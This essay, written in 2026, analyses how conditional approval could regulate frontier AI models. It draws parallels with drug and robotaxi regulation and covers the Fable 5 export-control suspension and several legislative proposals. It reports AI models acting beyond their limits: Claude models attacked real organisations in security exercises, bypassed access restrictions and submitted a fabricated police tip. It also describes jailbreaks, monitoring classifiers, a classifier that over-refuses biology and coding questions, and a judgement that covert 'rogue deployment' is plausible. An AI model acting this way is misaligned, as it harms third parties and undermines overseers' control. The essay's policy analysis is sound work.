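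Models have also treated real situations as tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Confusion doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked.

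Tests can also miss a dangerous ability that the testers fail to elicit, and outside testers get little chance to elicit it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside testers can often do little more than send a model questions, and that they get days rather than weeks to do it. Two of them, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving testers the deepest access, including the model's internal workings and the ability to retrain it, when the decision to release depends on the results, as it always would under a conditional approval.

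The results must also apply to what people use. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the software around it. They also note that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. A model that fails a hacking test on its own might pass with better tools a month later.

### Trusted users, withheld functions and caps

Developers already use exposure limits voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small set of organisations access, for defensive work, to Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Newstrends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test* cites a report that Anthropic presented the restricted access as a stopgap while it developed stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also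 released models to selected partners first.

A developer can withhold functions from everyone else. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added measures against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company called this a "precautionary and provisional action" because it had not yet settled whether the model was dangerous enough to need them (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude 4 You*). EPA did the opposite with clothianidin when it put off a warning until the study was in.

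Vetting users protects against misuse better than limiting their number. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in a million wants to do serious harm with it. Admitting a random 1% would still leave one such person on average, and one may be enough. Vetting could exclude nearly all such people, though it fails if somebody steals a trusted account. Capping each customer's use would hinder an attack that needs thousands of automated agents, but it would hardly hinder someone who needs only a few good answers.

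### Studies that could close the gap

The regulator would have to name particular studies in the evidence duty, as FDA did for Rezdiffra. To measure how much a model helps would-be attackers, researchers could randomly assign novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task with or without the model. A developer could pay skilled outsiders to try to break the model's safeguards for several months. The regulator could set deadlines for both studies and state in advance which results would count as failure.

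It is much less clear what study would show that a model won't act against its developer. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risks from automating AI research were low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Like the canola trial of clothianidin, such a survey could satisfy a duty to submit evidence without filling the gap in the safety evidence.

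Deadlines would not be enough either, since companies miss them even in drug regulation. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further studies.

Ordinary use would reveal common harms, such as fraud or damage to customers' files, but would provide very little evidence about rare catastrophes. A regulator applying the rule used for robotaxis would need about 150 years without a catastrophe to rule out a 2% annual chance that a model causes one. AI developers can count minor incidents, as researchers counted Waymo's minor crashes, but nobody knows how many correspond to one catastrophe.

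The evidence from use is also skewed. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four security incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible and fairly reassuring about ordinary customers, but it means a year of ordinary use would reveal little about what happens when a customer does give that instruction.

### Monitoring and the October 2026 report

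Supporters of early release can reply that developers log how people use hosted models, so they can find misuse that a refusal didn't stop. Anthropic's experience is some evidence for this. An employee told CyberScoop that the company doesn't rely on refusals alone, because users can get around any model's training. Anthropic discovered a Chinese hacking operation by combining automated detection with human investigators, who looked at many prompts together.

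Anthropic was slower to notice what its own models did. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

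Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions had forbidden logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They called the delay "unacceptable".

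The tip did little harm, but the delay matters because *D*, the withdrawal delay in the earlier formula, includes the time it takes to find evidence of harm in a hosted model's logs. A company that could switch off a model in an hour but needs 81 days to notice a problem responds more slowly than California's DMV, which suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash.

One of the four security incidents, from January 2026, took even longer to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff identified it in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. No drug regulator could review patients' experiences so thoroughly. But Claude might overlook the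 same things when it reviews a transcript as when it produces one, so an AI regulator would want someone else to check a sample.

Both companies have since tried to shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempted escapes from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's tools should alert its staff within 30 minutes and automatically pause the activity if the alert can't be resolved in that time. Anthropic has also cut live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. These changes are sensible, and outside testers could measure how often the tools miss something.

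A regulator would also need reports from people outside the company. The harm from the weedkiller Imprelis was visible in injured trees, but the Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written the tip. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

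### Switching a model off

If the developer hosts the model, withdrawal is technically simple because nobody has to collect stock from pharmacies or operate on a patient. The developer can also disable one function, restrict one group of customers or return to an earlier version. These steps are less drastic than full withdrawal and probably easier for a regulator to order. However, customers who have built products on a model would press the regulator to keep it available, as patients and families did with Elevidys.

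Conversion from conditional to full approval is harder to define for frontier AI than for a drug. Madrigal will have succeeded if its trial shows fewer cases of cirrhosis and death. There is no agreed result that would entitle a frontier model to full approval, so a regulator would have to write that standard before granting the first conditional approval.

### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell use drug regulation to identify the conditions that must hold before a regulator can require tests and base approval on them. The table compares those conditions with the situation for frontier AI in 2026.

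| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule | Partly met: each model has a name, but retraining and new tools change what it can do |
| Identifiable firms | The company that applies | Met for leading developers, less so for those who modify their models |
| Measurable risk | Known injuries with established statistics | Met for some common harms, not for catastrophes |
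| Observable testing | Registered trials | Met only as far as developers allow |
| Observable development | Hard to hide from regulators and insurers | Partly met: large training runs need large data centres |
| A supportive industry structure | A manageable number of firms, plus doctors and insurers | Few leading firms, but no equivalent of doctors |

A regulator could deal with the product problem by approving a model together with its safeguards, tools and permitted users. It would also list the changes that need fresh approval, as California does when a robotaxi company wants to drive in a new area. This would be laborious but feasible for a hosted model. Defining the product also matters for evidence. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator can pool reports from thousands of patients only because they all took the same drug.

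The small number of leading developers makes oversight much easier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment for which four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models. AI developers depend on their next model, much as drug companies earn more from new drugs than old ones, so both have a reason to stay on good terms with a regulator. But cheaper training could increase the number of firms, and some could move to countries with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell note, however, that Europe's drug standards were originally weaker than America's and moved towards them.

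Observing the tests takes many people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators receive hundreds of measurements from each bank every quarter. By comparison, METR's examination of Anthropic in autumn 2026 took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks.

In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions might not yet exist. The main obstacles they saw were the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Since then, a few companies have agreed to better access, which has reduced the first obstacle at those companies. Researchers have more to study after the incidents of 2026, but nobody has yet shown how to use those incidents to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

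### Use inside the developer

Most of the approvals described so far begin when a company wants to sell something. An AI developer can use a model for its own research long before then. Unlike a reactor without fuel, an unreleased model with access to a company's computers can already do damage. In its risk assessment, METR judged it plausible that agents working inside AI companies had both the ability and a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without anyone knowing. METR did not conclude that this had happened. A regulator concerned about this risk would have to require permission before extensive internal use, and perhaps before training.

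Conditional approval of frontier AI would depend on evidence that only the developer holds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an outsider can learn with the company's cooperation. METR's staff conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

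The public saw much less because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. But it said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

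The redactions in Anthropic's August risk report also affected what readers would conclude. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version, thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

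Secrecy alone would not prevent conditional approval. The FDA keeps much of what drug companies submit confidential, but its reviewers see the data and can refuse approval. METR saw Anthropic's data by agreement and had no power to refuse approval. A public inspector with a legal right to the same evidence could protect trade secrets and still act on what it found.

### A successor before the study ends

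If METR's estimate is right, a two-year study at Anthropic would now span about as much progress as four years did before, and the developer might retire the model before the results arrived. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, and progress on other abilities may be slower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the pace could increase further because METR saw no clear bottleneck. Using a naive extrapolation, he estimates that AI that improves itself without human researchers is less than a year away, but he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

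Results from an old model are useful only if they also apply to its successor. They probably do for account checks, logging and other safeguards that stay in place when the model changes. They are least reliable for abilities and motives, which a developer may alter in every round of training. A regulator could refuse to approve a successor until the developer finished the required studies of the previous model. This would give the developer a strong reason to finish them quickly, but it would also delay a safer successor.

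### People who never used the model

A patient who takes Rezdiffra accepts its risks in return for a possible benefit, but an AI model could harm many people who have never used it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

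Pesticides, reactors and robotaxis also endanger bystanders, but regulators can restrict them to certain crops, sites or streets. An AI agent can reach computers anywhere, and a pathogen made with AI's help can spread far beyond its maker. The size of the harm may therefore depend little on the number of users. Warnings and consent forms don't protect people outside the exposure limit, so a regulator would have to include harm to them when it sets the entry test.

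### Weights that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights. Once people have copies, the developer can't switch the copies off, correct them or see how people use them. Anyone with the skill can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Approving an open-weight release is therefore irreversible, and in the worked example, an irreversible approval turned a gain of 4 into a loss of 44.

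Open weights let researchers examine a model more closely than most outside testers can examine a hosted one, and users don't have to depend on a single company. A developer could get some of the evidence first by hosting the model under limits, then publish the weights if the results showed that the model could not cause catastrophic harm even after others had retrained it and added tools. That may be easy to show for a weak model, but a few days of testing is far too little for the most capable ones.

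### Where conditional approval could work

| Type of risk | Hosted, trusted users | Hosted, public | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, limited harm, such as fraud or false form submissions | Good fit | Good fit with active monitoring | Some evidence arrives, but withdrawal is impossible |
| Rare, catastrophic misuse | Possible if vetting works | Only after demanding tests of the safeguards | Only if the model lacks the ability, even after modification |
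| A model acting against its developer | Poor fit unless it covers internal use | Poor fit, for the same reason | Worst fit, since nobody can stop every copy |

Conditional approval of hosted models is about as well suited to frequent, limited harms as California's permits are to minor crashes. Evidence accumulates quickly, a single failure does little damage, and the developer can correct the model. The regulator would need access to the logs, and the law would have to require developers to report incidents promptly.

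Early access for trusted users can also be justified where the benefit is large, as when defenders search for software flaws before attackers find them. But trusted users' good behaviour is weak evidence of how the public would use the same model. The evidence for a wider release would have to come from studies completed beforehand. That approach is closer to Britain's interim acceptance of reactor designs than to accelerated approval of drugs.

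Conditional approval is least suited to a model that might act against its developer. The risk begins before the developer has a product to sell. A regulator could set a test for initial approval and restrict internal use, but could not yet specify a study whose results would justify full approval. Unless researchers develop one, each renewal would cover a more capable model on much the same incomplete evidence as the original approval.

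## Negotiated release: Fable 5 and voluntary federal review

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take a frontier model off the market three days after launch. It let the model return less than three weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards and agreed to report misuse. Congress had never created a procedure for approving AI models, so the Commerce Department used export controls, and Anthropic negotiated the terms privately with officials.

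### The order of 2 June

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and computer security. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

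Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model before others do.

The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". The order sets no period before public release, although *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 30 days that way. A covered model could spend 30 days with the government and then any length of time with selected companies before its public release. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed the government 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

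The order forbids using this part to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations for defensive security work.

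Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that US officials, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes a person close to the company as saying the government had approved the launch.

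Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and their report reached the administration. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down worldwide.

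Access to Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these users. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Restricting Mythos 5 to chosen users partly made up for its weaker safeguards.

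Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### An unusual use of export controls

The Commerce Department often sends private letters to computer chip exporters, telling them they need a licence for certain sales. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the method familiar but the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

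Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several legal problems. The department treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. One of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence services in specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive.

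Nationality was also a poor basis for dealing with a faulty safeguard. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in more than 99% of cases, the classifier stops the technique Amazon found. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

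The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it was refusing basic biology questions too.

The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported fault, but it is weak evidence of how well the model resists techniques that nobody has reported. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it invited outside researchers to submit new ones and began setting up a team to monitor the submissions around the clock. It also started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find.

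The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were already strong when the government suspended the model. Outsiders would need CAISI's own account to judge this, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews.

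In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic, which Frenkel and Swanson and DW both report:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for these models and future ones
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for tests. Officials could tell fairly easily whether Anthropic had reported a known attack, but they would struggle to show that it had not been "proactive" enough.

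### Whether the danger justified a shutdown

According to Freifeld's report for Reuters, Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not set out the evidence for this. The fear was reasonable, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards would have made those abilities available to anyone with an account.

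Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed no such thing. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

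Suppose Fable 5 provides 10 units of benefit a day, and a serious jailbreak would add 200 units of harm a day. Suspending it for a day is worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 10 / 200, or 5%. On the first evening, officials could reasonably have put the chance above that. But only harm beyond what attackers could already do should count, so both the probability and the added harm should have fallen once tests showed that older models could do the same things. A suspension of a day or two is much easier to defend than one of 18 days, unless the government had evidence that it has not disclosed.

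### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It gave the government the partners' names and called the arrangement a "short-term step". *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI released the models publicly on 9 July.

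The following week, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating who could use the latest models. In a repost of that report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denies that the government approves private companies' releases. This may be legally true of GPT-5.6, since OpenAI agreed to a request. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, because the government had just shut down a competitor's two best models in an evening.

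Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. On 4 August officials presented the voluntary framework to invited companies. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the June order does not require them to. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

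Developers could train models to do well or badly on cyber tests they had seen, which is a reason to keep those tests secret but doesn't explain why the rest of the framework is secret. A developer could learn what documents to submit, how long a review takes and how to contest the result without seeing the test questions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so those developers may have to guess at rules their larger competitors have read.

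Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out cheaper open models. This is sensible if those models are too weak to be dangerous. But if one becomes capable enough to do serious harm, its developer could release it without vetting, and nobody could reverse the release.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A short delay could give American defenders time to fix flaws. But Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch, and few other outsiders have had similar access to frontier models. A long delay would therefore remove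 one of the best independent checks.

### Comparison with a conditional approval

The June agreements contained some of the working parts of a conditional approval, but officials published few of the rules.

| Working part | What the government and companies did | What they did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Tested models before release | The standard that a model and its safeguards must meet |
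| Exposure limits | Restricted Mythos 5, and at first GPT-5.6, to selected organisations | How officials choose the organisations |
| Evidence duty | Anthropic promised tests and joint research | Any required study, deadline or definition of failure |
| Monitoring | Anthropic promised to report malicious activity | What it must report, and how soon |
| Conversion or withdrawal | Lutnick suspended and restored access by letter | Criteria, an expiry date or an appeal procedure |

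The June order uses classified tests of a model's capabilities to decide whether the framework covers that model. The tests do not determine whether its safeguards are good enough for release, so they are not an entry test in the sense used for drugs. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably score about the same with their safeguards off, although Fable 5 was meant for the public and Mythos 5 for a few defenders.

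The duty to produce further evidence was the weakest part of the arrangement. Unlike Madrigal with Rezdiffra, Anthropic does not have to complete any particular study of Fable 5, as far as the public knows, so no study result or missed deadline would automatically lead officials to reconsider its release. Lutnick's final letter also did not distinguish between provisional and full approval. Fable 5 is on sale, and the government can intervene again.

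Withdrawal was faster than in any of the other regimes, including California's suspension of Cruise, because Anthropic shut down its models the day it received the letter. But California's DMV gave its reasons publicly, and its current rules give a company a prompt hearing. Lutnick's restriction applied until further notice, according to Bloomberg, and the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of the jailbreak when the company complied.

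On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, what would persuade him to lift the restriction, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A company facing a suspension would normally find most of these answers in the law or the order itself.

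### The charge of licensing in disguise

Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He opposes an FDA for AI but thinks this system may be worse, because the FDA at least has an established process and must decide on technical grounds. Nobody outside the talks knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell or what would have made it safe enough.

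The charge fits the Mythos 5 episode well, since Anthropic needed a licence or an exemption. Londoño also argues that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable 5 case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic had taken part in government testing before the launch. It suggests that taking part doesn't protect a company from a later suspension.

In *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants mandatory review but shares much of this criticism. He argues that the suspension followed another company's complaint to officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety tests, rather than a systematic comparison of models. He considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for such comparisons. He also asks whether the government would have treated OpenAI the same way.

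Suspicion of favouritism had a basis. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons. In September Lutnick told Axios that he now trusted Anthropic, because "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026). But the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that its concern about cyberattacks was not just a pretext for punishing Anthropic. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

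Sexton and Londoño both want Congress to write the rules, though Londoño wants them to cover only significant risks and to limit the regulator's power. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts".

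## Proposals for a legal regime and what they leave out

Several proposals from 2026 would replace improvised measures like the controls on Fable 5 with rules set by law. Most would make developers disclose more and let officials intervene in an emergency. None combines a named study, a due date and a permission that ends if the study isn't delivered.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

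Such a developer would have to publish its risk assessments and their results before releasing a model, but it would not need anyone's permission to release it. It would also have to retain an "independent verification organization" (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, both for its products and for models it uses internally.

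The bill sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for urgent cases. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within that time, and so would an IVO have to alert the Commerce Secretary if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

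Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The EPA weighs the benefits and risks of pesticides in a similar way, but it can usually estimate the harm. An independent verification organization (IVO) would need probabilities that nobody yet knows how to estimate.

The bill is weakest when evidence is missing. The duty to hire an IVO starts at least a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client, so it never starts if no organisation qualifies. A developer that withheld records from its IVO could be fined up to $1 million a day, but its model would stay on sale. A year of fines at the maximum rate would total about what Madrigal earned from Rezdiffra in one quarter.

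The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Unlike a conditional approval for an animal drug, which the company must act to keep, the restriction would expire unless the government acted. Each year, a developer would have to renew only a statement of its owners, offices and contacts.

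States could not fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing new auditing duties on developers, including any approval required before release. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Democrats will then control both houses and that their senators are preparing a broader AI bill.

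### Anthropic's framework and Amodei's speed limit

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Developers would publish test results when they release a significantly more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish a review of it. Developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

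Under the options Anthropic offers lawmakers, an agency could fine a developer, stop it from deploying further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. A missing report would count as a violation, as would an evaluation that allowed too little time or access. This deals with missing evidence better than the FRONTIER Act does, because a developer that neglected its reports could lose the right to release its next model. But permission for the current model would have no end date. Anthropic also leaves open how much risk is too much, and whether the agency could act alone or would have to sue.

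The reporting deadlines in both proposals start when the developer learns of an incident, so they would not have made Anthropic notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police any sooner.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei supports this framework by comparing AI models to aircraft and says the government should be able to block or reverse a model's release. He argues that disclosure was enough in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that binding tests are now justified because the risks have appeared.

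By November, Amodei (2026) was calling for more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation. As Parekh summarises them, the government could block training runs as well as releases, and would hold back models whose abilities exceeded their safeguards. Developers would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days. Parekh's companion article, *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), notes that Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

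How much the wait slows a developer depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If the model would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets the developer back about three days of progress at the old pace, and a 75-day wait sets it back 15. If the model would make research five times as fast, a 75-day wait sets the developer back 300 days. The rule would therefore slow developers only slightly now, but severely if AI began to improve itself rapidly, which is what Amodei fears.

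A fixed wait gives evaluators time to work, but it ends on a set date regardless of what they find. It would require the developer to produce evidence only if the developer also had to pass a test before the wait could end. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. The same complaint applies to Amodei's capability thresholds until someone writes them down.

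An earlier academic scheme, Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), would require a regulator's approval before a very large training run and again before deployment. This is closer to full approval than to conditional approval, because the developer must show that the model is safe before proceeding. The first approval comes before the developer has spent most of its money, so the regulator can refuse more easily than the AEC could once a reactor was built.

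### Vetting and minimum standards

Sexton wants CAISI or licensed auditors to be required to decide whether each frontier model is safe to release. He points out that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to make that decision. Under his plan, defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first, and decisions to release or block it would be "time-bound and reversible". This comes closest to a conditional approval, but he doesn't specify how long a decision would last, what the developer would have to prove in the meantime, or whether the model would leave the market when the decision expired.

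In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes regulating developers' safety frameworks instead of approving models one at a time. The government would set minimum standards for the frameworks and send its own examiners to check them. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI was automating their research, and would report any material change within four business days.

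If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they settled it. This rule places the burden of doubt on the developer more clearly than any other proposal here. Officials could issue an emergency order, but it would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but permission for an individual model would have no expiry date.

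| Proposal | Before release | Evidence owed afterwards | Does permission lapse? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published risk assessments | An IVO's report every six months | No | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Anthropic's framework | Tests and a published summary | A risk report every six months, with outside review | No | An agency or a court |
| Sexton's plan | A decision that the model is safe to release | Continuing evaluations, without dates | "Time-bound", but with no period given | CAISI or licensed auditors |
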